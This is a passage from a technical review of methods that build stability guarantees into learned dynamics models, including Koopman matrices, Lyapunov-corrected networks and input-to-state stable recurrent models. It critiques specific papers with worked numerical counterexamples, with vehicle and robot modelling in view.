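Conversely, any Schur-stable A has some W with W > AᵀWA. Setting M₁₁ = M₂₂ = W, M₂₁ = WA and R = 0 returns A. R is therefore not needed to represent every stable matrix, though it gives the optimizer more ways to reach each one. L and R together have 5N² entries, compared with N² in A.

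The formula does not enforce a minimum rate of decay. If L has rows (1, 0) and (1, 0), then a = 1/(1 + ε). With ε = 10⁻⁸, the value in Fan and colleagues' experiments, the state would take about 69 million steps to halve. Their software, PyTorch, defaults to 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds 1 + 10⁻⁸ to 1, so a would be exactly 1. Training is unlikely to produce such an L, but an engineer can prevent the problem by multiplying the finished matrix by 0.99, which keeps the magnitude of every eigenvalue at or below 0.99.

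For vehicles that are unstable without control, Fan and colleagues use the same formula to constrain A + BK, the matrix of the closed loop with feedback u = Kz, instead of A. The constraint therefore allows the unstable vehicle described earlier, which mild feedback stabilizes. On an artificial linear system, their method's computing time grew much more slowly with dimension than that of a projection method that solves a separate optimization problem at every iteration.

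### Continuous time: rotation minus damping

In continuous time, the model predicts a rate of change ż = Kz, and K must be Hurwitz-stable. (K here is the transition matrix, not a feedback gain.) A natural way to build one is

K = S − D,

where S is skew-symmetric, meaning Sᵀ = −S, and D is symmetric. The skew-symmetric part only rotates the state, because zᵀSz = 0. The squared length of the state therefore changes at the rate −2zᵀDz. If D is positive definite, the length always falls, and if D is only non-negative, it never rises.

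*Input-to-State Stable Bundle Koopman Neural ODEs for Learning Controlled Dynamics* (Feng, 2026) uses this form with D = ½QᵀQ. Small networks compute Q and S from a measured property of the environment, such as road friction or payload, and the encoder also depends on this property. "Bundle" refers to the separate latent region the model assigns to each environment.

Feng describes K as Hurwitz by construction, but the formula guarantees only that K + Kᵀ = −QᵀQ has no positive eigenvalues. If Q = 0 and S has rows (0, 1) and (−1, 0), the eigenvalues of K are i and −i, and the state circles forever. A bounded input at the same frequency makes the state grow without limit. Feng says that training enforces strict stability by requiring Q to have full rank, but the published loss has no term that enforces this.

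Full rank in Q is sufficient for the state to decay to zero, but not necessary. With the same S and a Q that has rows (1, 0) and (0, 0), only the first coordinate has damping, but the rotation keeps moving the state into that coordinate, and both eigenvalues have real part −0.25. Setting D = ½QᵀQ + εI with ε > 0 gives a simpler guarantee, because the length of the state then falls at least as fast as e^(−εt) for every Q.

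The complete model also adds a neural correction r to the linear part:

ψ̇ = Kψ + Bu + r,

where ψ is the latent state. Feng restricts r by requiring rᵀ(ψ − r/κ) ≥ 0 for some positive κ. This allows r = κψ, which pushes the state directly away from zero. With one variable, Q = 1 and κ = 1, the linear part is −0.5ψ and the total is +0.5ψ, so the model is unstable although K is Hurwitz-stable.

Feng's proof of input-to-state stability therefore assumes a further matrix inequality that includes the slope of r. Feng reports that this inequality was feasible in all test episodes, compared with 94% for an earlier Koopman method. The test episodes cannot show that the inequality holds for latent states they never visit, so Feng's conclusion that the form of K makes later checks unnecessary does not follow.

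With ε fixed, this form does not include every Hurwitz-stable matrix. Fan and colleagues give a continuous-time formula that does:

K = (NNᵀ + εI)⁻¹(−QQᵀ − εI + ½(R − Rᵀ)).

The inverse at the front of the formula changes the measure of squared length from zᵀz to zᵀWz, where W = NNᵀ + εI. The sum WK + KᵀW equals −2QQᵀ − 2εI, so zᵀWz always falls. For one variable, the formula is k = −(q² + ε)/(n² + ε), which is negative for all q and n.

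### When the matrix changes at every step

The formulas that cover all stable matrices no longer guarantee stability if a network supplies new parameters at each step. Fan and colleagues' discrete-time formula can produce both S₁ and S₂, and a rollout that alternates between them diverges. Their papers use a constant matrix, so this problem does not affect their results.

Models whose matrices change with a measured parameter can use a Schur decomposition, A = UTUᵀ, where U is orthogonal and T is upper triangular. The eigenvalues of A are the diagonal entries of T, so keeping those entries below 1 in magnitude makes A Schur-stable. Complex eigenvalues need 2 × 2 blocks on the diagonal. A network that can choose U at every step can still produce a diverging rollout, because S₁ and S₂ both fit this form: S₁ is already triangular, and swapping its two coordinates gives S₂. All rollouts decay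 if U is fixed, every T is triangular with diagonal entries at most g < 1 in magnitude, and the other entries are bounded.

Beckers and colleagues write a Koopman matrix as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal. The entries of Σ are the matrix's singular values, and the largest equals its spectral norm. A sigmoid function limits these values, and building U and V as products of reflections keeps them orthogonal. If the limit is fixed below 1, every step shrinks the Euclidean length of the state, even if the matrix changes between steps.

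The table compares the constructions, with g a fixed number below 1 and ε a fixed positive number.

| Construction | Constant matrices it covers | Decay when the matrix changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2(M₁₁ + M₂₂ + R − Rᵀ)⁻¹M₂₁ | All Schur-stable matrices | Not guaranteed |
| UTUᵀ, diagonal of T below 1 in size | All Schur-stable matrices with real eigenvalues | Guaranteed if U is fixed, the diagonal is at most g in size and the other entries are bounded |
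| UΣVᵀ, singular values at most g | Spectral norm at most g | Guaranteed |
| Absolute row sums at most g | Largest row sum at most g | Guaranteed |
| S − ½QᵀQ − εI (continuous time) | K + Kᵀ at most −2εI | Guaranteed |

Limiting singular values excludes fewer useful matrices than it seems to, because every constant Schur-stable matrix meets the limit in suitable coordinates, which a flexible encoder can learn. For example, S₁ has a spectral norm of 2.12, but dividing the first coordinate by ten turns S₁ into rows (0.5, 0.2) and (0, 0.5), with a norm of 0.61. The restriction matters more when the matrix changes, because one set of coordinates then has to work throughout.

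### A Koopman model of an electric car

*Deep Koopman Operator-informed Safety Command Governor for Autonomous Vehicles* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) models a car with a motor in each wheel. The state consists of forward speed, lateral velocity and yaw rate, and the inputs are total drive torque and steering angle. A network with three hidden layers of 128 units computes 12 features, which are combined with the three measured quantities to form a 15-dimensional latent state. Two linear layers without biases serve as A and B. Training minimizes the prediction error over 20 steps of 0.05 seconds.

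Chen and colleagues place no stability constraint on A and do not report its eigenvalues. They use "lateral stability" to describe the car, which they try to keep within a chosen range of lateral velocities and yaw rates. Their controller changes the requested torque as little as possible while keeping the predicted next state on course to stay in that range. In a test with a simulated car connected to real-time control hardware, the controller kept the car within the range and took an average of 0.1 milliseconds per decision. It predicts only one step ahead, so it does not rely on long rollouts.

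Even a stable A would not guarantee stable rollouts in this model. In the published equations, the model keeps only the three physical quantities after each step and encodes them again. Suppose the encoder maps x to (x, 3x) and A has rows (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 0.5). Both eigenvalues are 0.5, but re-encoding gives x(t+1) = 0.5x + 0.5 × 3x = 2x, so the prediction doubles at every step. The guarantee for A applies only if the model carries the whole latent state forward.

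Chen and colleagues report a root-mean-square one-step error in forward speed of 0.258 m/s for the Koopman model, compared with 0.545 m/s for a physical model with a detailed tyre formula, 2.082 m/s for a plain feedforward network (MLP) and 2.152 m/s for an LSTM. The comparison with the two networks is unfair because, according to the paper's description, they receive only torque and steering as inputs, while the Koopman model also receives the current speed.

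All four errors are also surprisingly large for a prediction 0.05 seconds ahead. On the test road, with a friction coefficient of 0.85, braking can change a car's speed by at most about 0.42 m/s in that time. Predicting no change would therefore have been more accurate than the physical model and both networks, and in gentle driving, more accurate than the Koopman model too.

For cars 150 kg heavier or lighter than in training, Chen and colleagues report lateral-velocity errors of 0.013 and 0.022 m/s for the Koopman model, lower than those of the physical model. The forward-speed results are unclear because they state in one place that the physical model was more accurate and in another that the Koopman model was.

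### What a stability constraint does to accuracy

A stable matrix keeps the effect of encoder errors bounded, but the bound can be large. Suppose φ(f(x)) differs from Aφ(x) by at most e. Fan and colleagues bound the resulting latent error by Ce/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the size of A's largest eigenvalue and C is the largest value of ‖Aʲ‖/ρʲ over all j. They state that C is always finite, but for the earlier matrix with rows (0.9, 5) and (0, 0.9), the ratio grows without limit as j increases. Replacing ρ with any slightly larger number below 1 makes C finite and the bound valid. For that matrix, a constant error of 0.001 in the second coordinate eventually shifts the first by 0.5, which is 500 times the error.

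Because a stability constraint reduces the set of models that training can choose from, it cannot improve the best possible fit to the training data, but it can improve predictions on new data if the real system is stable. Fan and colleagues tested this on recordings of people drawing letters and shapes, in which every movement ends at a fixed point. They trained one model per shape and tested each on a drawing left out of training.

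The unconstrained Koopman model had the lowest training error, but the stable model had the lowest median test error. The unconstrained model's squared error was higher than that of always predicting zero in 15 tests, compared with one test for the stable model and none for SOC. When Fan and colleagues shifted the starting point slightly, rollouts of the stable model converged, while the unconstrained model sometimes behaved unpredictably. SOC also constrains the matrix but had relatively high training and test errors, so accuracy depends partly on how a model enforces stability.

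Feng's model had a prediction error of 0.101 on a pendulum and a pole on a cart, against 0.241 for an unconstrained neural model. On a wheeled robot and a robot arm, its error was 0.134, against 0.318 for the unconstrained model. The error was 58% lower in both cases, but the models also differ in their encoders and their treatment of the environment. Feng did not test the full model without its stability constraint, so it is unclear how much the constraint contributed.

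A model can also pass a short test even if its stability constraint is wrong for the system. Beckers and colleagues fitted their stable Koopman matrix to the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system that settles into a repeating cycle, and the predictions stayed close to the true motion for 500 steps. But the latent state of a strictly stable model without inputs must decay to zero, so the predicted oscillation eventually stops. With an eigenvalue of magnitude 0.9999, the oscillation would keep 95% of its amplitude after 500 steps but only 37% after 10,000.

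In *Interpretable learning of effective dynamics for multiscale systems*, Menier, Kaltenbach and colleagues (2023) avoid this by leaving the main latent matrix unconstrained and adding a nonlinear correction. The correction uses memory variables that decay because their matrix is diagonal with negative entries. On a steadily oscillating model of excitable cells, the predictions stayed on the true cycle for 8,000 seconds. The correction was about a tenth as large as the linear part, but Menier and colleagues say a purely linear model would have drifted from the true motion. The decaying memory does not make the combined model stable, because the correction feeds back into the latent state.

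## Learning nonlinear dynamics together with a Lyapunov function

The constructions in the previous section restrict a matrix, whereas Manek and Kolter use an ordinary network to model any nonlinear motion and correct its output wherever it would break stability. A second network supplies a Lyapunov function V, and training fits both networks to the data at once. Finding a Lyapunov function for fixed dynamics is usually hard. Here the dynamics can still change, so the model can adjust them to be stable under whatever V the second network supplies. The correction is part of the model rather than a term in the training loss, so the model is stable even with random weights.

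### Correcting a proposed motion

Let p(x) be the rate of change that the first network proposes at state x. The gradient ∇V(x) points in the direction in which V rises fastest, and a state moving with velocity ẋ changes V at the rate ∇V(x)ᵀẋ. Manek and Kolter require V to fall at least in proportion to its own size:

∇V(x)ᵀẋ ≤ −αV(x),

where α is a positive constant fixed in advance. At each state, the velocities that satisfy this inequality lie on one side of a plane. A proposal on the allowed side passes unchanged. Any other proposal moves to the nearest allowed velocity, which gives the formula

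ẋ = p(x) − ∇V(x) × max(0, ∇V(x)ᵀp(x) + αV(x)) / |∇V(x)|².

If V(x) = |x|², α = 0.5 and the proposed motion at x = (1, 0) is p = (0.3, 1), then the gradient of V is (2, 0) and V would rise at a rate of 0.6. It must instead fall at a rate of at least αV(x) = 0.5, so the proposal exceeds the limit by 1.1. Dividing this excess by |∇V|² = 4 gives 0.275, and subtracting 0.275 × (2, 0) from p gives (−0.25, 1), for which V falls at a rate of exactly 0.5. The second component stays at 1 because motion in that direction does not change V at this state. A proposal of (−0.4, 1) would be left unchanged, since V would already fall at a rate of 0.8.

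The training loss measures the difference between the corrected motion and the recorded motion. A V that fits the data poorly requires large corrections, which raise the loss, so minimizing the loss also trains V.

### Why V comes from a convex network

If V had a local minimum away from the equilibrium, its gradient would be zero there. No velocity could then make V fall, and the formula would divide by zero. Convex functions do not have this problem. If V is convex and V(0) = 0, then

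∇V(x)ᵀx ≥ V(x),

so the gradient cannot vanish anywhere that V is positive.

An input-convex neural network computes a convex function g(x) whatever its weights are. Its layers are

h₁ = σ(W₀x + b₀) and hᵢ₊₁ = σ(Uᵢhᵢ + Wᵢx + bᵢ),

where the entries of each Uᵢ are positive and σ is convex and never decreases. A sum of convex functions with positive weights is convex, and applying σ to it keeps it convex, so the property carries through from layer to layer. The entries of Wᵢ can have any sign because they multiply x directly. Manek and Kolter then set

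V(x) = σ(g(x) − g(0)) + ε|x|²,

with a small positive ε. Since σ is zero for negative inputs, the first term is never negative, and the second makes V positive everywhere except at zero. For σ they use a ReLU whose corner they replace with a short piece of parabola, so that V has a gradient everywhere.

Because V is convex, the inequality above implies that V rises along any motion that points straight away from the equilibrium. The model therefore cannot represent a system that moves this way at even one state, even if the system later returns. For example, it cannot represent a robot arm that has to back straight away from its target to get around an obstacle.

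To relax the restriction, Manek and Kolter suggest passing x through an invertible function F before it enters g, which allows V to have curved, non-convex level sets. They state that their theorem still holds, but the term ε|x|² can create a new local minimum. Suppose the region where the first term is zero is shaped like a horseshoe, with the equilibrium at the tip of one arm. On the other arm, V is just ε|x|², which is smallest at the point facing the equilibrium across the gap. Moving along that arm raises ε|x|², and moving into the gap soon raises the first term, so V has a local minimum near that point. Replacing ε|x|² with ε|F(x) − F(0)|² prevents this, provided that F and its inverse stretch distances by at most a constant factor.

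### The stability proof and its assumptions

The proof of global exponential stability starts from two bounds,

ε|x|² ≤ V(x) ≤ M|x|² for some M.

The lower bound follows directly from the definition of V. The upper bound holds because the first term of V is at most quadratic near zero and grows no faster than a straight line far away. Since V falls at a rate of at least αV, it satisfies V(x(t)) ≤ e^(−αt) V(x(0)). Combining the three inequalities gives

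|x(t)| ≤ √(M/ε) e^(−αt/2) |x(0)|.

The published bound uses M/ε instead of √(M/ε), which is also correct but looser. With ε = 0.01 and M = 1, the square-root bound means the state may grow to ten times its initial size before it decays.

The bound also sets a minimum decay rate. With α = 0.5, every rollout must eventually shrink at least as fast as e^(−0.25t). If a real vehicle's lateral velocity decays as e^(−0.1t), the model cannot match it with any V, so α must be small enough to allow the slowest decay in the data.

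Kashima, Yoshiuchi and Kawano (2022), in *Learning Stabilizable Deep Dynamics Models*, state that the proposed motion must be zero at the equilibrium, a condition the original theorem leaves out. If instead p(0) = (0, 1), with V = |x|² as before, the correction leaves a sideways velocity of about 1 at the state (0.001, 0), and this velocity does not shrink as the state approaches zero along the same axis. At zero, the correction formula is 0/0. Subtracting the constant p(0) from the network's output meets the condition.

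### Pendulums and video textures

Manek and Kolter tested the method on simulated damped pendulums with one to eight rigid links. The state holds the angle and angular velocity of every link, so the eight-link pendulum has 16 state variables. They trained on states paired with their exact rates of change. The network for the proposed motion had two hidden layers of 100 units, and the network for V had two of 60.

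For the eight-link pendulum, the errors of both the stable model and an unconstrained network rose at first. The stable model's error later fell, while the unconstrained network's kept rising. The stable model also had lower average error over 999 steps as the number of links varied. The late fall in error is limited evidence that the model learned the swing well, because the real pendulum comes to rest hanging down and the stable model must end in the same state whatever it has learned. Even a model that stopped moving almost at once would show the same late fall. The early part of the rollout, where both errors grew, is a better test of how well the model learned the swing.

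A real pendulum does not fully satisfy the model's guarantee. When the pendulum is balanced upright and motionless, its rate of change is zero. The correction allows a zero rate only at the chosen equilibrium, so the model must be wrong at the upright position.

The second test used video textures, which are clips of continuous natural motion. An encoder mapped each frame to a 320-dimensional latent state, the stable model advanced that state in time, and a decoder turned the result back into an image. Manek and Kolter trained all three parts together on pairs of successive frames, then generated long videos from a single frame. When an unconstrained network replaced the stable model, the latent state quickly diverged and the video froze, while the stable model kept producing realistic frames. Manek and Kolter give no numerical score for the videos. The theorem implies that the stable model's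 video must eventually freeze too, because its latent state decays to zero.

### A stable equation can still give an unstable rollout

The theorem applies to the exact solution of a differential equation, but a computer advances the state in steps. Euler's method adds the step length times the current rate. In the earlier example ẋ = −30x, with steps of 0.1 seconds, it doubles the size of the state at every step. The correction does not prevent this, because V = x² falls at a rate of 60V and the correction therefore leaves the equation unchanged for any α up to 60. Euler's method makes this state decay only if the steps are shorter than 1/15 of a second. A more accurate method may not help enough. The standard fourth-order Runge–Kutta method, with the same step, multiplies the state by 1.375. An implicit Euler step, which uses the rate at the new state instead of the old one, divides the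 state by 4, but for a neural network it requires solving a nonlinear equation at every step.

Sideways velocity, like fast decay, can make an Euler step move the state away from zero. In the worked projection, the corrected velocity was (−0.25, 1) at the state (1, 0). An Euler step of length h takes the state to (1 − 0.25h, h), which is closer to zero only if h is below 0.47. If the sideways velocity were 10 instead of 1, h would have to be below 0.005. The correction puts no limit on sideways velocity, so no single step length is safe for all weights.

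The video model's published training equation uses the corrected output directly as the next latent state, although the theorem treats that output as a rate of change. In the same example, the next state would be (−0.25, 1), which is slightly longer than (1, 0), so V would rise.

### Guarantees for discrete steps and random models

*Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* removes the dependence on step length by applying the Lyapunov condition to the predicted next state. If p(x) is now the proposed next state, the condition is V(p(x)) ≤ βV(x), with β fixed below 1. When a proposal breaks the condition, the model multiplies it by

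γ = βV(x)/V(p(x)).

For convex V with V(0) = 0, V(γp) is at most γV(p), which equals βV(x), so the scaled state always meets the condition.

This factor often shrinks the prediction more than necessary. For example, if V = |x|², β = 0.9, x = (1, 0) and the proposal is p = (1.2, 0.5), then V(p) = 1.69 and γ is 0.53. Scaling p by γ gives (0.64, 0.27), where V is 0.48. The condition only requires V to be at most 0.9, so a factor of 0.73 would have been enough.

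A second version of the method, which also works when V is not convex, searches numerically for the factor γ at which V(γp) equals βV(x) exactly. In a test on a simulated two-variable system, rollouts from both convex models departed from the true path, while the non-convex model followed it more closely. The difference may not be due to convexity alone, because the convex models also used the factor that shrinks too much. The numerical search made the model 1.5 to 3 times slower.

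The search stops at a tolerance, which weakens the guarantee near the equilibrium. V is certain to fall only while the tolerance is at most (1 − β)V(x). The experiments used β = 0.99 and a tolerance of 0.001, so the guarantee no longer holds once V drops below 0.1. The search narrows an interval that contains the right factor. Using the lower end of that interval would avoid the problem, because V is already low enough there.

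For random motion, the network outputs a mixture of Gaussian distributions for the next state. The method makes V decrease along the sequence of predicted means and shrinks the variance in proportion to V at the mean, so the spread disappears as the mean settles. V at each predicted mean must be compared with V at the previous mean, not at the previous sampled state. In the earlier scalar model with a random coefficient, each predicted mean is smaller than the sampled state before it and the spread is proportional to that mean, yet the mean square grows. When training uses separate pairs of states, only the sampled state is available for comparison, and *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* warns that using sampled states throughout a rollout may not ensure stability.

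### Settling into a cycle

Some machines, such as a walking robot that repeats its gait, should not come to rest. *Learning Dynamics Models with Stable Invariant Sets* (Takeishi and Kawahara, 2020) replaces the single equilibrium with an invariant set, such as a repeating cycle or a line of equilibria. Trajectories never leave an invariant set once they are inside it.

Takeishi and Kawahara's V measures the state's distance from the set instead of from zero, and the correction makes V decrease outside the set. This brings trajectories to the set but does not keep them there, so a second correction removes any velocity that would carry a state off it. Since engineers rarely know the exact shape of a cycle, they place a simple shape, such as a circle, in a latent space, and an invertible network φ learns to deform that shape into the cycle.

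The published formula for returning to the original space is wrong because it applies φ⁻¹, which maps latent states to original states, to the latent velocity. The latent velocity should instead be multiplied by the inverse of φ's Jacobian. For example, with φ(x) = x + 1 and latent dynamics ż = −z, the state should rest at x = −1, where z = 0. The published formula gives ẋ = −x − 2, which is −1 at that point, so the state moves away and settles at x = −2.

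The error does not affect Takeishi and Kawahara's test on a system that settles into a known circle, because there φ leaves the state unchanged. They trained on four trajectories of 20 points each, and their model had lower errors than an unconstrained one throughout the test rollouts. In a larger test, they used a learned φ to predict the vortices that form behind a cylinder in a flowing fluid. They compressed 89,351 measurements per snapshot to 26 variables and trained only on the period before the flow settled into a regular oscillation. The model predicted a plausible oscillation, slightly out of phase with the true one. An unconstrained model and one with a stable equilibrium both failed to reproduce the oscillation. Part of this success comes from specifying in advance that a cycle exists. Because the compression discards some information, the guarantee applies to the 26 variables and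 not to the full flow. Each training update took about 100 milliseconds, compared with 30 for the unconstrained model.

### Models with control inputs

None of these guarantees covers systems with an input such as steering. Extending them by letting the proposed motion depend on the command u, and correcting it in the same way for every u, removes most of the command's effect. Suppose a system follows ẋ = −x + u, so that a constant command of 2 takes it to x = 2. With V = x² and α = 0.5, the correction changes the velocity at x = 1 from +1 to −0.25. The model then predicts that the state returns to zero whatever the command. Min, Richards and Azizan (2023) also object, in *Data-Driven Control with Inherent Lyapunov Stability*, that such a model could represent only systems that every possible command stabilizes. One alternative is to project the model onto the set of systems whose gain from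 input to output stays within a limit.

Kashima and colleagues apply the Lyapunov condition to the closed loop instead. They consider systems of the form

ẋ = f(x) + G(x)u,

where G, the effect of the commands, is known. Three networks learn the motion f, a controller u = k(x) and V. The correction changes f only if V would fall too slowly under that controller. The model can therefore be unstable without control. For example, ẋ = 0.5x + u with the controller u = −x becomes ẋ = −0.5x, which meets the condition for V = x² and α = 0.5, so the unstable term 0.5x remains in the model.

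Kashima and colleagues tested the method on a Van der Pol oscillator, whose equilibrium at zero is unstable, using 10,000 training points. The learned model reproduced the oscillator's cycle, and in simulation the learned controller brought both the model and the true system to rest. They also proved that the controller stabilizes the true system if the error in f is small enough throughout a region around zero. Their first model violated this condition at 13 of the 10,000 points. After they changed two settings, the condition held at every point, but the controller issued much larger commands.

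They conclude that the second controller is guaranteed to stabilize the true system, but this does not follow from a check at separate points. The condition is especially hard to meet near zero, where the permitted error shrinks with |x|². If the model's slope at the equilibrium is slightly wrong, its error shrinks only in proportion to |x|, so it exceeds the permitted error close enough to zero.

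Min and colleagues drop the requirement that G be known. Their method, CoILS, learns a general dynamics model f(x, u), a Lyapunov function V and a controller with bounded commands. At each state, it uses the controller's command to compute one correction, then adds that correction to the prediction for every possible command. The correction therefore doesn't change the differences the network learned between predictions for different commands.

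CoILS does not require V to be convex, so the gradient of V can be zero away from the equilibrium. To avoid dividing by zero, Min and colleagues replace |∇V|² in the correction's denominator with 0.001 wherever it is smaller than that, which makes the correction too weak there. They argue that the problem disappears after training because a V that falls everywhere cannot have a zero gradient, but this assumes what the correction was supposed to ensure. The gradient is always small near the equilibrium, and if the quadratic term in their V dominates there, the correction is too weak within about 0.03 of it.

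Their theorem about the true system promises only that it reaches a neighbourhood of zero with radius r, which avoids the difficulty with slopes. It requires

(L + L\*)δ + e < αεr²/M.

L and L\* are the Lipschitz constants of the true system and the model, e is the largest error at a training sample, and M bounds the gradient of V outside the neighbourhood. δ is the largest distance from any state, paired with the controller's command, to the nearest sample. If α = 1, ε = 0.5, r = 0.1, M = 1 and L + L\* = 10, δ must be below 0.0005 even with no error at the samples. The experiments used 100,000 samples. With two state variables and one command, that many samples spread evenly through a unit cube would be about 0.02 apart. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but a dataset of this size is far too sparse to meet its condition in this example.

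### Adapting to a new system from examples

The models above each learn one fixed system, but a vehicle's load and tyres change. In *LILAD*, Jena, Li and Xie (2025) train two transformers on many versions of a system, one to predict the next state and one to supply V. Both networks adapt to a new version from 128 to 256 examples of a state and the state that followed it, without any change to their weights. During training, a penalty discourages predictions that raise V. Afterwards, a numerical search finds a factor by which to scale each prediction that would break the Lyapunov condition, as in the non-convex method described earlier.

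Jena and colleagues tested LILAD on five simulated systems without control inputs, using 20 rollouts for each of the first four. The table compares LILAD's mean absolute error with that of the same kind of transformer without the stability parts.

| System | State variables | Without stability parts | LILAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.018 | 0.004 |
| Double pendulum | 4 | 0.039 | 0.011 |
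| Five linked power grids | 5 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Epidemic in two populations | 8 | 0.022 | 0.017 |
| Heat spreading over a surface | 100 | 6.354 | 0.060 |

On the power grids, LILAD had a higher root-mean-square error, 0.012 against 0.009. The epidemic result is also close, since errors varied between rollouts by about as much as their averages. The difference was by far the largest on the heat model, where LILAD's predictions always converged to zero but the unconstrained predictions sometimes did not. The comparison does not separate the effect of the scaling factor from that of the training penalty.

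The scaling factor can make predictions jump. If V is not convex, it may rise, dip and rise again along the straight line from zero to the proposed state, so several factors can satisfy the equation. LILAD takes the largest, but a slight change in the state can remove that solution, and the factor then drops to a much smaller one. *Almost Surely Stable Deep Dynamics* rules this out by assuming that V keeps rising along every such line, but LILAD's transformer does not enforce this condition.

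The guarantee also holds only while the examples stay the same, because V depends on them. If a car replaced its examples every few seconds, it would also replace V each time. The state could then grow even though each V falls while it is in use, just as the state diverges when the system alternates between S₁ and S₂, although each matrix is stable on its own.

Jena and colleagues assume that every version of the system is exponentially stable at zero. Their scaling factor enforces a return to zero even if that assumption is false. A car with a misaligned wheel drifts into a slight, steady turn when the driver lets go of the steering wheel, but the model would predict that it straightens out. More training examples of the turn would not change this prediction. All of these methods require an engineer to know in advance where the vehicle settles, or at least what kind of cycle it settles into.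 Some vehicles have no stable equilibrium without control.

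## Limiting how far inputs and small input changes can move the prediction

Most of the Lyapunov constructions in the previous section describe motion without commands, but a driving model has to predict the effect of steering, braking and throttle. A guarantee for such a model can limit the size of its state, the energy of its output, or how much its prediction changes when the commands change slightly. Only the last of these rules out abrupt jumps in the prediction, which can happen even when the state and output energy are bounded.

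### A recurrent network with a fixed linear term

Salem (2016), in *A Basic Recurrent Neural Network Model*, adds a linear term to an ordinary recurrent network:

z(t+1) = Az(t) + Uσ(z(t)) + Wu(t) + b.

The engineer chooses a stable matrix A before training, for example 0.9 times the identity, and training adjusts only the other weights. Salem's proof of BIBO stability treats everything except Az(t) as a bounded disturbance. If A = αI and the disturbance never exceeds m, then |z(t+1)| ≤ α|z(t)| + m, so the state settles within m/(1 − α) of zero.

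The proof assumes that Uσ(z) stays bounded, which is true if σ levels off, as tanh does. But in that case the ordinary network is bounded even without the linear term, because its state is Uσ(z) + Wu + b. Salem mistakenly says that this state can grow without limit even when σ levels off. The linear term does give the network a longer memory.

For a ReLU, which Salem also allows, the linear term alone does not keep the state bounded. In a one-unit network with α = 0.5 and U = 0.6, each step multiplies a positive state by 1.1. Requiring α + ‖U‖ < 1 would prevent this growth, since a ReLU never increases the size of its input.

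The worked version of the proof also uses |z|² as its Lyapunov function, which requires the spectral norm of A to be below 1. Salem requires only that the eigenvalues of A be below 1, which does not guarantee that the spectral norm is. The problem does not arise if A is a multiple of the identity.

Even where the bound is correct, nearly identical starting states can end far apart, as in the earlier tanh network. With α = 0.5, U = 1, σ = tanh and no input, the bound is 2, but states that start at ±0.001 end near ±1.92. Salem reports no experiments.

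### Coupled oscillators learned from images

Stölzle and Della Santina (2024), in *Input-to-State Stable Coupled Oscillator Networks*, prove input-to-state stability (ISS) for a latent model that behaves like a set of masses on damped springs. An encoder turns an image into the positions q of the masses, and the model predicts their accelerations:

q̈ = g(u) − Kq − Dq̇ − tanh(Wq + b).

K contains the spring stiffnesses and D the damping. A learned function g turns the command into a force. After a change of coordinates, the model has kinetic and potential energy, like a mechanical system. Training builds the mass, stiffness and damping matrices from factors that keep them positive definite, which guarantees a single equilibrium.

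Energy alone is not a strict Lyapunov function, because damping removes no energy at the instant a mass stops to turn back. Stölzle and Della Santina therefore add a small multiple of position times velocity to the energy, and the sum decreases at every state except the equilibrium. With a force present, the sum still decreases whenever the state is large enough compared with the force.

Their gain formula is valid but very loose for small forces. For one oscillator with mass, stiffness, damping and W all equal to 1 and b = 0, a constant force of 1 moves the mass by 0.52, while the formula gives a bound of about 7.5 even with the most favourable settings. For a force of 0.01, the mass moves by 0.005 and the bound is about 0.49, almost 100 times as much.

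The formula is so loose because it bounds the potential energy of the tanh force by a multiple of the displacement. Near the equilibrium, this energy is at most half the displacement squared. Using this tighter bound in the same proof lowers the second figure to about 0.075.

The gain also applies to the learned force g(u), not directly to the command u, so a slight change in steering can change the force a lot if g is steep. ISS does not rule out jumps caused by the oscillators themselves. For example, a lightly damped spring whose stiffness depends on displacement can have two different steady oscillations under the same periodic force.

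Stölzle and Della Santina trained the model on simulated videos of 32 × 32 pixels. The table compares the root-mean-square prediction errors of the model's small version, a gated recurrent unit (GRU, a simpler relative of the LSTM), and a plain network that predicts accelerations without a stability constraint.

| Simulated system | GRU | Unconstrained accelerations | Coupled oscillators |
|---|---|---|---|
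| Mass and spring | 0.027 | 0.033 | 0.030 |
| Pendulum | 0.146 | 0.165 | 0.130 |
| Double pendulum | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.132 |
| Soft robot, one segment that bends, shears and stretches | 0.113 | 0.249 | 0.199 |
| Soft robot, two bending segments | 0.095 | 0.104 | 0.100 |
| Soft robot, three bending segments | 0.215 | 0.190 | 0.179 |

The stability constraint reduces accuracy only slightly on most of these systems, but the GRU was much more accurate on the one-segment robot. The oscillator model has 34 parameters for the mass and spring, compared with 3,368 for an unconstrained neural differential equation.

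In a control test, a simulated two-segment robot followed seven target shapes using only images. The average curvature error was 2.12 rad/m with a controller that used the oscillators' learned potential energy, and 4.08 rad/m without the potential-energy term. A controller based on the unconstrained acceleration model had an error of 2.88 rad/m. The oscillator model predicted less accurately than the unconstrained model (0.163 against 0.110), so its advantage in control probably came from its mechanical structure.

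Stölzle and Della Santina say the model may not suit mobile robots. Its springs always pull the state back to one equilibrium, whereas a parked car stays wherever the driver leaves it.

### An explicit gain formula that fails a simple check

Feng and He (2026), in *Safe Data-Driven Control and Dynamical Learning via Constrained Neural Architectures and Koopman Operators*, give a much simpler ISS gain. Their latent model is

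ż = Az + r(z) + Bu,

where r is a neural correction that must satisfy rᵀ(z − r/κ) ≥ 0, the same restriction as in Feng's bundle model. If a certain matrix inequality has a solution P, they claim that a disturbance w moves the prediction error by at most γ|w| in the long run, apart from a small offset. The gain γ is the square root of P's largest eigenvalue divided by its smallest.

With one state variable, the two eigenvalues are the same, so the formula always gives γ = 1. If A = −0.6 and r = 0, the inequality holds with P = 1, κ = 0.05 and a multiplier of 0.2, but a constant disturbance of 1 produces an error of 1/0.6 ≈ 1.67. Doubling the formula's result makes it valid when r = 0.

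A nonzero r causes a more serious problem. The restriction limits the size of r at a single state, but the proof applies it to the difference between two states, which would require a limit on r's slope. Suppose r is 0 up to z = 9.99, rises steeply to 0.5 at z = 10 and stays there. This r satisfies the restriction with κ = 0.05, and the matrix inequality still holds. With B = 1 and a constant input of 5.8, however, the model has stable equilibria at 9.67 and 10.5, so two rollouts with identical inputs can stay 0.83 apart forever.

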